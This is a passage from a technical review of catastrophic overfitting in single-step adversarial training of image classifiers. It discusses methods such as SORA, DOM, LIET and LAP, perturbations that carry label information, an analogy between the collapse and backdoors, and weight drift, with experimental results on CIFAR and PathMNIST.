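The two methods also treat large gradients differently. ATAS takes shorter steps on images with large gradients. In the quadratic model, the best step is $g/h$, so at a fixed curvature $h$, a larger gradient calls for a longer step. The two rules agree only if the curvature grows with the square of the gradient. The loss surfaces in the sorting experiment look more distorted around the images with the largest gradients, but the researchers did not measure how fast the distortion grows.

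### Epsilon overfitting

SORA is meant to solve a problem that Teymourian and colleagues call epsilon overfitting. The network learns to resist perturbations of the size used in training but fails at other sizes, even in the same direction. They say this happens when training uses fairly large perturbations that vary little in size or direction.

In one experiment, a collapsed PreAct ResNet-18's accuracy against FGSM rose from 38.2% at 3/255 to 91.3% at 5/255, then fell to 58.1% at 9/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. Its PGD accuracy was below 1% at every size tested. An ordinary robust network's accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation grows. Larger training budgets moved the peak to larger perturbations, so its position reflects the attack used in training. Smaller budgets made the peak sharper.

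This pattern resembles what Kim and colleagues called decision-boundary distortion. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test with full-size PGD perturbations also counts against the claim that a fixed perturbation size causes epsilon overfitting. A fixed size may allow it but does not produce it alone.

In SORA's ablation tests on PathMNIST, the full method reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Removing the random variation between pixel values lowered this only to 45.4%, while removing the estimated limit on the step lowered it to 17.2%. Choosing a suitable step size evidently mattered far more on this dataset than varying it from pixel to pixel, although SORA kept its random start and a limit that changed during training.

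On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA's estimate had little effect because the limit stayed at the cap for almost the whole run. SORA therefore amounted to adding random steps to random noise, which is close to N-FGSM. The two methods also had similar accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 43.8% for SORA and 44.0% for N-FGSM. At 16/255, SORA had lower PGD-10 accuracy than N-FGSM (27.1% against 29.2%) but higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%).

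PathMNIST is a better test than CIFAR-10 because one-step training is much less stable on it. With the same settings as on CIFAR-10, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 50.7% for ten-step PGD. These results support the quadratic model as a practical guide to the step size. Whether a vision transformer collapses also evidently depends on the dataset. A small one trained with plain FGSM kept 25.4% PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 without collapsing, but on PathMNIST it ended with 82.4% under FGSM and 8.2% under PGD-10.

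### Over-memorization

Runqi Lin, Chaojian Yu and Tongliang Liu also joined a broader attempt to explain overfitting through individual training examples. In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) looked for a behaviour common to ordinary, multi-step adversarial and single-step adversarial training. They found that when overfitting begins, the network suddenly becomes very confident about some training examples, which they call over-memorization.

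In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of examples with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20% soon after the learning rate dropped. The network remembered these new low-loss examples unusually well, and their loss rose by only about 0.01 after the researchers removed them from training. Training without them lowered test error from 4.84% to 4.42%, but training without the examples that already had a low loss before overfitting raised it to 5.57%.

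During catastrophic overfitting, the network's confidence makes the same jump on clean images, even though the network never sees them in this kind of training. Lin and colleagues ranked the images by their loss with and without the perturbation and divided each ranking into tenths. The most confident tenths overlapped by about 90%, so the clean loss is enough to find most of the images on which the network is most confident after perturbation.

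Their remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), acts on images whose clean loss is below a threshold. One version removes these images from the update. The other applies random changes to them and repeats this a few times if the loss stays low. The table gives final accuracies for random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RandAugment is a standard set of random image changes.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
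|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DOM, removal | 71.66% | 47.09% | 17.10% |
| RandAugment alone | 84.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DOM with RandAugment | 84.52% | 50.10% | 42.53% |

The removal version is weak evidence for the theory. The 30-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack means that most of its apparent robustness is an artefact of PGD. Lin and colleagues also set a very high loss threshold of 2.0, not far below the 2.3 that pure guessing gives. The method therefore removed every image for which the network gave the correct class a probability above about 14%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold was 4.6, almost exactly the loss from guessing. At these settings, DOM trains only on images that the network has barely learned or gets wrong, a much more drastic change than removing a few memorized examples.

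The version with RandAugment is more convincing, because its accuracy holds up under AutoAttack and RandAugment without DOM did not prevent the collapse. But DOM applies the augmentation repeatedly and chooses images by their loss, so the benefit could come from stronger changes to the data as well as from less memorization. The benefit also depends on the type of augmentation. With AugMix, DOM worked on CIFAR-10 but ended at 0.00% on CIFAR-100.

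Any collapse that makes the training attack harmless would also be expected to make the network suddenly confident, since it then trains on images that are easy to classify. Lin and colleagues leave the underlying mechanism open, but their account points to different examples from those in the vicious circle. If an image's clean loss is near zero, the attack can barely lower it, so the examples whose loss falls most under attack must be ones that the network still classifies with low confidence.

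## Perturbations that carry label information, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, He and colleagues showed that after catastrophic overfitting, a network can classify an FGSM image by its perturbation, regardless of what the photograph shows. Label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in 2016, had already suggested that a network can use an FGSM perturbation to identify the correct label. But many later explanations assumed that the perturbation is nearly meaningless after catastrophic overfitting, and that the network classifies FGSM images much as it classifies clean ones.

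### Self-fitting

The formula for the gradient shows how the label gets into the perturbation. Let $z_c$ be the network's score for class $c$, and $p_c$ the probability it gives that class. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c p_c\,\nabla_x z_c \;-\; \nabla_x z_y .$$

The label $y$ determines which class's score gradient is subtracted, and FGSM then keeps only the sign of each component of the result. The perturbations for two photographs with the same label can therefore share a pattern if the network's scores respond to similar pixel patterns in both.

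He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in a perturbation: data-information, which comes from the image, and self-information, which comes from the network's weights, including the last-layer weights that the label selects. They offer no procedure for separating the two, which they say is hard because the network receives only the sum of image and perturbation during training.

Adversarial training needs perturbations that depend on both the network's weights and the image. If the perturbation depended only on the weights, the network might learn to resist only a few specific attacks. If it depended only on the image, the network would learn to resist only attacks computed without access to its weights.

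Self-fitting is a shortcut in which the network learns to recognise the self-information and returns the label it indicates.

### Changing the label but not the photograph

To test for self-fitting, He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. The network collapsed in epoch 23 at 8/255 and in epoch 10 at 16/255. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted that label. FGSM moves an image away from its given label, so an ordinary network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time.

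The collapsed network predicted the random label up to about 40% of the time at 8/255 and more than 90% of the time at 16/255. One random label in ten is correct by chance, and the network predicts nearly all of those. Among the wrong labels, the rate is therefore up to about $(0.40-0.10)/0.90$, or 33%, at 8/255 and at least 89% at 16/255.

High curvature could make the network's predictions on such images erratic, but curvature alone would not make them match the label used in the attack. At 16/255, the network clearly used label information in the perturbation. At 8/255, its predictions did not follow the perturbation for about two-thirds of the wrong labels, even though its robust accuracy had fallen to zero.

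The timing also complicates the suggestion by He and colleagues that self-fitting could be a primary cause of catastrophic overfitting. Robustness disappeared suddenly, while the random-label rate increased gradually as training continued after the collapse. Much of the network's ability to recognise the label therefore seems to have developed after it had lost its robustness.

### How a network could recognise the label

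A small example shows how this could work. There are two classes, +1 and −1, and $u$ measures how strongly an image contains some pattern, in units of 1/255. The network returns +1 if its score is positive. At first the score is $u$, which lies between −4 and 4 for clean images. With a budget of 8, FGSM moves an image of class +1 from $u = 2$ to $u = -6$, so the network misclassifies it.

Training could fix this by adding two ReLU units:

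$$s(u) = u - 8\max(u-4,\,0) + 8\max(-u-4,\,0).$$

| Input | u | Score with the two units | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FGSM, label +1 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| Same direction, step of 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| FGSM, label −1 | 10 | −38 | 10 |

The added units are inactive on clean images. A value outside the normal range can only come from a perturbation, and its sign reveals the label, since FGSM lowers $u$ for label +1 and raises it for label −1. The network therefore returns whichever label the attack used. A step of 5 does not activate the units, so it still fools the network. Steps of this size fall in the misclassified pocket that Kim and colleagues described. He and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where small steps fooled the network but steps close to the full budget made it predict the label used in the attack.

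The example also suggests why larger budgets make self-fitting easier. With a budget of only 4, FGSM would move the image from 2 to −2, an ordinary value for a clean image of the other class, so no threshold on $u$ could separate the perturbed image from clean ones.

### Channels that respond to the perturbation

He and colleagues looked for such specialised units in the first layer of their networks, which in a ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each containing the output of one filter. They measured how much each channel's output varied across the FGSM training images. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before and many others hardly varied at all, a pattern they called channel differentiation.

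They then removed the channel with the highest variance from networks trained at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | FGSM accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust | 75.2% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, collapsed | 75.9% | 99.3% | 13.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 76.4% | 51.2% | 31.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, collapsed | 79.2% | 99.5% | 7.1% |

Removing this channel from the collapsed ResNet-18 changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the channel mattered almost exclusively for FGSM images. In the collapsed WideResNet, however, removing one of only 16 first-layer channels also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

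The small example behaves the same way. Removing the two added units leaves the clean score unchanged and makes FGSM harmful again. But the channel might instead have made the gradient unreliable, in which case removing it would let FGSM find harmful perturbations. The edge-detecting filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network made the gradient unreliable in this way. The high-variance channels also had filters with high-variance weights, which suggests that they too detect fine detail.

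When He and colleagues removed the channel and continued training, the network soon regained its robustness but later collapsed again, so it can evidently develop a replacement for the channel.

They also tested whether a better starting point for the attack would help, by running seven-step PGD on each image before adding the FGSM step at 16/255. The network sometimes regained robustness but eventually collapsed, which fits their view that a large enough final step can carry the label wherever it starts. Multi-step training at 16/255 also collapsed when its individual steps were 12/255 or larger, and more steps did not prevent this.

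A variant of GradAlign compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM image, instead of at a randomly perturbed one. It did not prevent the collapse. He and colleagues attribute this failure to the label information in the FGSM image, which the network can use to satisfy the penalty. Curvature could also explain it, because similar gradients at the two ends of the FGSM step do not rule out sharp bends elsewhere.

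### Separate pathways for data and attack

A year later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, argued that high variance is a poor way to identify the responsible channels, because channels that extract information from photographs can vary a lot as well. They measured instead how much the perturbation changes the network's internal outputs. For $M$ images and the outputs $h_i$ at point $i$ in the network, the average change is

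$$V_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x \|h_i(x)-h_i(x+\delta)\|_2 .$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 12/255 with FGSM-MEP, a one-step method that starts each attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs. In the earlier parts of the network, the changes stayed small while training was stable and jumped when the network collapsed. At the first point they measured, a few channels, the same ones for different images, accounted for most of the jump.

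Next, they computed adversarial examples on the collapsed network before setting these channels to zero. Accuracy on the attacked images increased, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. Since they fixed the perturbations beforehand, the gain cannot come from a weaker attack on the altered network. Removing the same number of high-variance channels gave lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

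Zhao and colleagues concluded that the attack covers the information from the photograph with strong signals in a few channels rather than destroying it. They acknowledge that the signals and the information are not fully separated, because removing channels always affected clean accuracy, and removing too many reduced it sharply.

Different attacks explain why this result appears to contradict the earlier pruning result, where removing a channel lowered accuracy on FGSM images. A full FGSM step at the training budget indicates the correct label, so a channel that recognises it raises accuracy. PGD can find perturbations that drive the same channels towards a wrong label. Zhao and colleagues also attacked at 16/255, which is larger than the training budget.

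They then tried to control the collapse through the channels by penalizing the difference between the network's internal outputs for attacked and randomly perturbed images. The penalty prevented collapse when they applied it at the second of five points in the network. With a penalty weight of 200 there, the network reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 29.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 16/255. At the other four points, training either collapsed or failed to learn at every weight they tried.

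In the opposite experiment, they trained at 8/255, where their baseline was stable, and rewarded large differences in selected channels. The network collapsed when they selected the top 10% of channels but not the top 1%, and training failed altogether at 20%. This shows that a highly sensitive pathway can produce a collapse. But the added loss also trained the network to classify attacked images without the selected channels, so it directly encouraged the division that the experiment was meant to test.

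Zhao and colleagues suggested that catastrophic overfitting may not need solving. Adding random noise of up to 16/255 to each test image raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a network trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255 from 0.00% to 26.89%. A collapsed network trained with FGSM-MEP reached 43.5% with noise, along with 88.5% clean accuracy.

These numbers are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows about the noise can average gradients over many random draws and search for perturbations that survive it. The FGSM-MEP network's accuracy was also 15 points higher under 50-step PGD (58.5%) than under AutoAttack, which is another warning sign. The experiment does show that many perturbations that fool a collapsed network are fragile. Perturbations that exploit a few sensitive channels would be fragile, but so would ones that land in a narrow misclassified pocket.

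### Label information that transfers between images

If the label information depends mainly on the network, a perturbation computed on one image should also move the network's predictions on other images towards the same class. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) tested this with the same kind of FGSM training as He and colleagues. The researchers computed perturbations for a class on one image, added them to other images, and checked whether the network's predictions moved towards that class. The table gives averages over five seeds. If the perturbations carried no transferable information, the predicted probability of that class should rise for about 50% of images and should be about 10%.

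| Source image | Probability rises, 16/255 | Assigned to the class, 16/255 | Assigned to the class, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform black | 42.2% | 20.3% | 10.1% |
| Uniform mid-grey | 81.8% | 44.5% | 10.5% |
| Average training image | 81.4% | 45.5% | 10.6% |
| Random noise | 50.7% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| One test photograph | 73.1% | 26.1% | 10.1% |

At 16/255, a perturbation computed on a plain grey square could often determine how the network classified an unrelated photograph. The share of photographs assigned to the class varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

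At 8/255, there was almost no transfer, although training also collapsed. This result and the random-label rate of about 40% suggest that the label information at the smaller budget depends largely on the individual image. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a universal pattern for each class.

The proposed remedy, Label Information Elimination Training (LIET), tries to remove the shared part. It computes a pattern for each class $c$ on a grey image,

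$$I_c = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_{\text{grey}},c)\right),$$

and randomly adds the pattern for the correct class to each training image or subtracts it. It then computes the FGSM perturbation from there. Suppose that the FGSM step consisted entirely of this pattern. After a subtraction, the two would cancel, leaving an image without label information. After an addition, clipping to the budget would leave the pattern at its usual strength. The network would then see the pattern in only half of its training images and could not rely on it alone.

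LIET also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and uses label smoothing (less than full certainty in the training labels) and a running average of the weights. The researchers tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.8% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 74 |
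| N-FGSM | 48.0% | 22.5% | 63.1% | 74 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 25.2% | 52.7% | 101 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.3% | 25.1% | 71.1% | 358 |

LIET matched multi-step training under AutoAttack in less than a third of the time, though its clean accuracy at 16/255 was 18 points lower. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing label information, because at 16/255 LIET also replaces between none and all of each class pattern with random noise of up to twice the budget, and omits clipping. N-FGSM uses the same noise range and also omits clipping, and it prevents catastrophic overfitting at that budget without class patterns.

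### Backdoors and unlearnable examples

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as a target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but returns the target class whenever the trigger is present. The earlier datasets with protective noise, known as unlearnable examples, work similarly, but their labels stay correct.

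In 2026, the group that had studied the sensitive channels proposed that catastrophic overfitting belongs to the same family as backdoors. In this account, FGSM adds the trigger during training, the label stays correct, and the network learns to rely on the perturbation. The group pointed to three similarities with backdoors: the network processes the photograph and the perturbation through separate pathways, those pathways lead to different predictions, and a component of the perturbation distinguishes the classes across images.

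On clean images, a network with a backdoor is about as accurate as an ordinary one, while a network trained on sufficiently strong unlearnable examples performs close to chance. A network with catastrophic overfitting falls in between. Weak unlearnable noise does little harm. The group therefore described catastrophic overfitting as a variant of unlearnable examples with a weak trigger.

### Can a trigger be present if the perturbations overlap?

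The group's own measurements seem to be evidence against a trigger. Perturbations from different classes overlapped in distance comparisons after the collapse, whereas one might expect separate clusters if each class had its own trigger. Compared with PGD training, FGSM perturbations within a class were also less similar to one another, although the network's predictions on FGSM images of the same class were more uniform.

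The group replied that the perturbations consist mostly of features that do not distinguish the classes, with only a small contribution from the trigger. A calculation shows that this is possible. Suppose that each class has a random pattern of +1s and −1s over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and that a perturbation's signs match its class pattern at 55% of positions instead of 50%. Two perturbations of the same class then agree at

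$$0.55^2+0.45^2 = 50.5\%$$

of positions, and two from different classes at about 50%. Chance variation in this percentage is about 0.9 points, so the distances overlap almost completely.

A detector given the pattern does much better. Multiplying the perturbation's signs by the pattern gives an average of 0.10, while chance variation is only $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, so the label is easy to recover from the perturbation alone. It is harder to recover from the attacked image, because the photograph also overlaps with the pattern by about 1/255, and the trigger contributes only 1.6/255 at a budget of 16/255 and 0.8/255 at 8/255. Filters that respond to fine detail would suppress much of the photograph and make the trigger easier to detect, which would fit the high-frequency channels that He and colleagues found.

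Overlap between classes is thus compatible with a weak trigger. It is equally compatible with no trigger, so the distances cannot settle the question.

### Penalising the class average

The group kept a running average of the signs of a class's perturbations to find what they have in common. Averaging reduces the parts specific to individual images. In the example above, each value of the class pattern contributes 0.10, while the chance variation in an average over 5,000 images is about 0.014, so the pattern would become visible.

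They then added a penalty on these class-consistent features to training at 16/255. With random-start FGSM and a ResNet-18, the penalty raised final PGD-10 accuracy from 0.00% to 33.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.00% to 16.57% on CIFAR-100. With FGSM-MEP on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 11.40% to 37.25%. PGD-10 overstates the robustness of these networks at such a large budget. The CIFAR-10 network trained with random-start FGSM and the penalty had 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

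It isn't obvious how a penalty on gradient signs could affect training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves all the signs the same, as it does the count of abnormal examples. A penalty that depended only on the signs would have no effect.

The group's method detaches the sign perturbations that enter the class average, so the training software treats them as constants and no gradients pass through the average. The average serves as a fixed reference, and the penalty has to affect the weights through another quantity that varies smoothly, such as the unsigned gradient or the network's outputs.

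The group took the penalty's success as confirmation that the triggers exist. But a penalty that acts through the unsigned gradient also changes the shape of the loss, and one that acts through the outputs can make them less sensitive to perturbations. Either change can prevent a collapse without acting on a trigger, as GradAlign and the penalty on internal outputs did. Shuffling the class averages between classes as a control would show whether the class information matters.

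A direct test would extract the triggers and use them to cause a collapse in a new network. The group left this for future work.

### Repairing a collapsed network

If collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should reverse it. The group waited for a network to collapse during training, then fine-tuned it for one epoch on clean images. The table shows final results for random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with three runs per method.

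| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| Train all layers | 73.79% | 34.35% | 15.11% | 3 of 3 |
| Train only the first layers | 78.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| Reset and freeze the first layers, train the rest | 72.82% | 34.04% | 15.22% | 3 of 3 |
| Reset the first layers, train all | 72.82% | 34.02% | 15.28% | 3 of 3 |

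The epoch of clean training probably disrupted the shortcut, so that FGSM training could make the network robust again, since clean training does not normally produce robustness by itself. In earlier experiments, a few batches of PGD training had reversed a collapse that was just beginning. The newer result shows that recovery does not require a stronger attack, which fits the idea that the network has to unlearn its response to the perturbation.

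The repairs were less reliable with FGSM-MEP. Training only the first layers worked in one run of three, and so did resetting and freezing them. The group found that collapse tends to recur after a temporary repair. They expected this because backdoor removal is designed for a network that has finished training, whereas here the training that produced the shortcut continues.

### Suppressing extreme weights

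For a lasting remedy, the group compared the weights of stable and collapsed networks. The collapsed ones contained outliers, weights far from the average of their layer. They suspected that these weights form the pathway for the perturbation, and added the penalty

$$\sum_l\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+10^{-5}}-10\right)|w-\bar w_l|,$$

where $W_l$ contains the weights of convolutional layer $l$ and $\bar w_l$ is their average absolute value. A weight of twice the average has its deviation multiplied by $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. At 15 times the average, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55. The penalty thus hardly affects ordinary weights but strongly discourages extreme ones.

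At 16/255, the penalty kept all three runs stable with both training methods. It raised final PGD-10 accuracy from 0.00% to 36.21% with random-start FGSM and from 13.13% to 40.06% with FGSM-MEP. AutoAttack accuracy with the penalty was 15.70% and 22.21%, respectively, about the same as with the group's 2024 method. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping extreme weights helped but left training unstable.

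The group also used the penalty in standard training on unlearnable examples with one noise pattern per class. At a noise strength of 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from chance level to 86.48%, almost matching adversarial training while taking less than half the time. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57%. According to the group, a stronger pattern is easy to associate with the label directly, so the network does not need extreme weights to detect it.

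The same penalty works on both phenomena when the pattern is weak, which is some of the better evidence that they are connected. But the penalty might work simply because it prevents a network from relying on a few very sensitive filters, whatever they detect. Noise also helps in both cases. Adding random noise to images with an individual unlearnable perturbation raised clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%, and the noise in N-FGSM prevents a collapse.

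### Features in the data and features made by the attack

The patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues planted were in the training images before training began, and in the test images too. A trigger created by FGSM appears only when the attack runs, and it changes during training because it depends on the network's current weights. A network that relies on a planted pattern can classify clean test images from the same dataset, but a network that relies on an FGSM trigger can't use it on clean images because they don't contain it.

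A network that relies heavily on the perturbation should therefore be less accurate on clean images. In the backdoor experiments on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 that had collapsed under random-start FGSM training at 16/255 classified 39.4% of clean images correctly, but 52.4% of images with the random starting noise added. A network trained with the class-average penalty remained stable and reached 48.7% on clean images. Evidently, the collapsed network's training had not been equivalent to training on clean images.

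At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy usually rises during a collapse. The random-label rate is also lower at this budget, and perturbations hardly transfer between images. The network must still be learning a lot from the images themselves, so a trigger in the perturbation explains less of its behaviour than at 16/255.

The low-pass experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also suggests that the attack's ability to write a label into the image is not sufficient for a collapse. Filtering the photographs prevented a collapse at 8/255, even though FGSM could still add fine patterns of its own.

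The two kinds of feature could contribute at different stages. Non-robust features in the photographs might make the network more non-linear, and the network might then learn to recognise its own perturbations once they stopped being harmful. In the planted-feature experiments, FGSM perturbations looked like noise after the collapse, but a pattern that matches only 55% of the signs would also look like noise. Repeating the random-label test every few batches, on both planted and ordinary images, would show whether the network starts to follow the attack's label before or after its accuracy under PGD falls.

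## Explanations based on layers and weights, 2024 to 2026

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, compared networks before and after catastrophic overfitting, one layer at a time, and traced the collapse in robustness to large weights near the input. Pan instead compared whole sets of weights and concluded that they drift into the collapsed state with almost no influence from the training loss.

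### Distortion in the first layers

Lin and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. Before, during and after the collapse, they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time (layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, counting from the input) and recorded how much the loss changed.

When the network was most robust, the noise had little effect in any layer, and the least effect in the first layers. When catastrophic overfitting began, the first layers became sensitive to it, while the last layers barely changed. Afterwards, the first layers were the most sensitive.

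A change in a late layer can make an early layer look distorted, so this test does not prove that the first layers themselves changed. For example, a network that multiplies its input $x$ by three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn has the score $s = c\,b\,a\,x$. Its sensitivity to the first weight is $\partial s/\partial a = c\,b\,x$. If the last weight $c$ doubles, this sensitivity doubles even though $a$ is unchanged, while the sensitivity to $c$ stays at $b\,a\,x$.

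A second measurement by Lin and colleagues makes this less likely. They computed the singular values of the convolutional weights, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. These values were fairly even before the collapse and much more spread out afterwards, and the largest ones in the first layers nearly tripled. The early weights had therefore changed in a way that would amplify certain patterns in the image or the perturbation.

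### Pseudo-robust shortcuts

Lin and colleagues proposed that a collapsed network depends on "pseudo-robust shortcuts". These are paths through a few large weights in the early layers that protect the network against the one-step attack without making it robust. To test this, they removed weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network.

Removing random weights lowered FGSM accuracy from 26% to as little as 6%, while PGD accuracy rose slightly. Removing the smallest weights had almost no effect. Removing the largest 10% lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect.

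The best evidence is that FGSM and PGD accuracy moved in opposite directions. In an ordinary robust network, damage that makes FGSM more effective should also make PGD more effective. The result agrees with He and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which removing one first-layer channel from a collapsed network cut most of its FGSM accuracy.

The recovery of robustness is much weaker evidence. A network that assigned every CIFAR-10 image to the same class would have 10% accuracy under any attack, so a rise in PGD accuracy to 2.65% could mean that the damaged network responds less to its input. PGD accuracy rose further as Lin and colleagues removed more large weights, but that would also happen if the network were becoming less responsive. The initial FGSM accuracy of 26% is also low for a shortcut that supposedly protects almost perfectly against FGSM. Zhao and colleagues measured 76.6%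 for a collapsed ResNet-18 at the same budget.

### Perturbing the weights during training

If the network depends on a stable route through a few weights, disturbing those weights during training should keep the route from forming. Lin and colleagues called their method Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP). Before each update, it moves the weights $w_l$ of layer $l$ in the direction that raises the loss:

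$$\nu_l = \lambda_l\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_{w_l}L}{\|\nabla_{w_l}L\|},\qquad \lambda_l=\beta\left[1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right].$$

In the second formula, $L$ is the number of layers, $\beta$ sets the overall strength, and $\gamma$ is 0.3. With 17 layers, the first layer gets the full strength $\beta$, the second gets 35% of $\beta$, the fifth 16%, and the last 0.6%. The backward pass that produces the FGSM perturbation also provides the weight gradients, so LAP adds only about 7% to the training time.

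On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, LAP raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of random-start FGSM from 0.00% to 15.69%. N-FGSM, which had not collapsed without LAP, improved from 18.58% to 19.55%. At 32/255, N-FGSM ended at 0.00% without LAP and 8.85% with it, compared with 10.88% for ten-step PGD training.

Several variants show which parts of the method matter. AWP, in the table, is an earlier method that perturbs the weights without accumulating the perturbations. All the networks were trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255.

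| Weight perturbation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAP | 64.83% | 15.69% |
| LAP with a random direction | 53.87% | 11.22% |
| AWP, with perturbations kept | 30.00% | 12.53% |
| Original AWP | 88.47% | 0.00% |

Perturbing the weights in a random direction also prevented the collapse, so the perturbation does not have to target the shortcut, but it does have to stay in the weights. LAP never removes the perturbation, so each update includes a small step that raises the loss. These steps could disrupt any fragile arrangement of the weights, whether or not it is a shortcut. LAP also failed when it perturbed only the first layer, so later layers contribute too.

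Lin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the expected error under weight perturbations. Its last term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_l \frac{1}{2\lambda_l^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. With their setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the tiny $\lambda_l$ of the last layer alone makes this term larger than 40. Guessing gives a loss of only 2.3, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings.

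Zhao and colleagues also treat extreme weights as the route for the perturbation, and their method penalizes weight outliers. They argue that making all the weights robust to perturbation, as LAP does, limits how well a network can fit clean images. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, their penalty gave 15.70% AutoAttack accuracy, almost the same as LAP, and 74.84% clean accuracy, ten points higher than LAP. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so the difference in clean accuracy may not come from the penalty alone.

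### Weight drift

Pan asked how far a collapsed network is from a robust one, and whether training has any reason to move between them. During plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, he saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights $w$. The other was a running average $\bar w$, which training updates after each batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w .$$

Over 100 batches, the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while their clean accuracy rose. In the same batches, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44–46% PGD-10 accuracy and a cosine of at least 0.75 throughout.

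Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

and recomputed the training attack at each point. He did this for six pairs of checkpoints from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and the collapsed weights had no lower loss than the average. On the paths that ended after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value, with the steep part beginning 60–80% of the way along.

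He concluded that the network drifts away from robustness on a plateau in the loss. If the loss is nearly the same in the robust and collapsed states, gradient descent does little to correct random movements between them, and these movements can add up until the network is no longer robust.

It is not very surprising that the averaged weights survive, because the collapse takes place within 100 batches and the average spans roughly 2,000, or five epochs. After 100 batches, the weights from those batches make up only $1-0.9995^{100}$, or about 5%, of the average.

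Pan argues that the average also cancels the drift, because the effect of random noise on an average over $T$ steps shrinks as $\sigma^2/T$. That formula applies to the average of the individual steps, but $\bar w$ averages the positions those steps lead to. If each step is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the position after $T$ steps has variance $\sigma^2T$, and the plain average of all the positions has variance of about $\sigma^2T/3$. Both variances grow with $T$, so averaging the positions delays the drift and reduces it somewhat but does not remove it.

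Earlier benchmark runs partly fit this. The current weights collapsed in 11 runs on CIFAR-10. In four of these, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven they had not collapsed by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which the records allow a comparison.

### Which images lose robustness first

Images fail at different times during the collapse, although it looks simultaneous in an accuracy curve. Pan attacked 1,000 held-out images at each checkpoint, always from the same PGD starting points. He counted an image as lost at the first of three consecutive checkpoints where the attack succeeded. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image.

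The images that failed early had smaller margins on clean inputs. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The median margin was 1.02 for the early failures and 1.62 for the rest. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images and not only on chance in one run.

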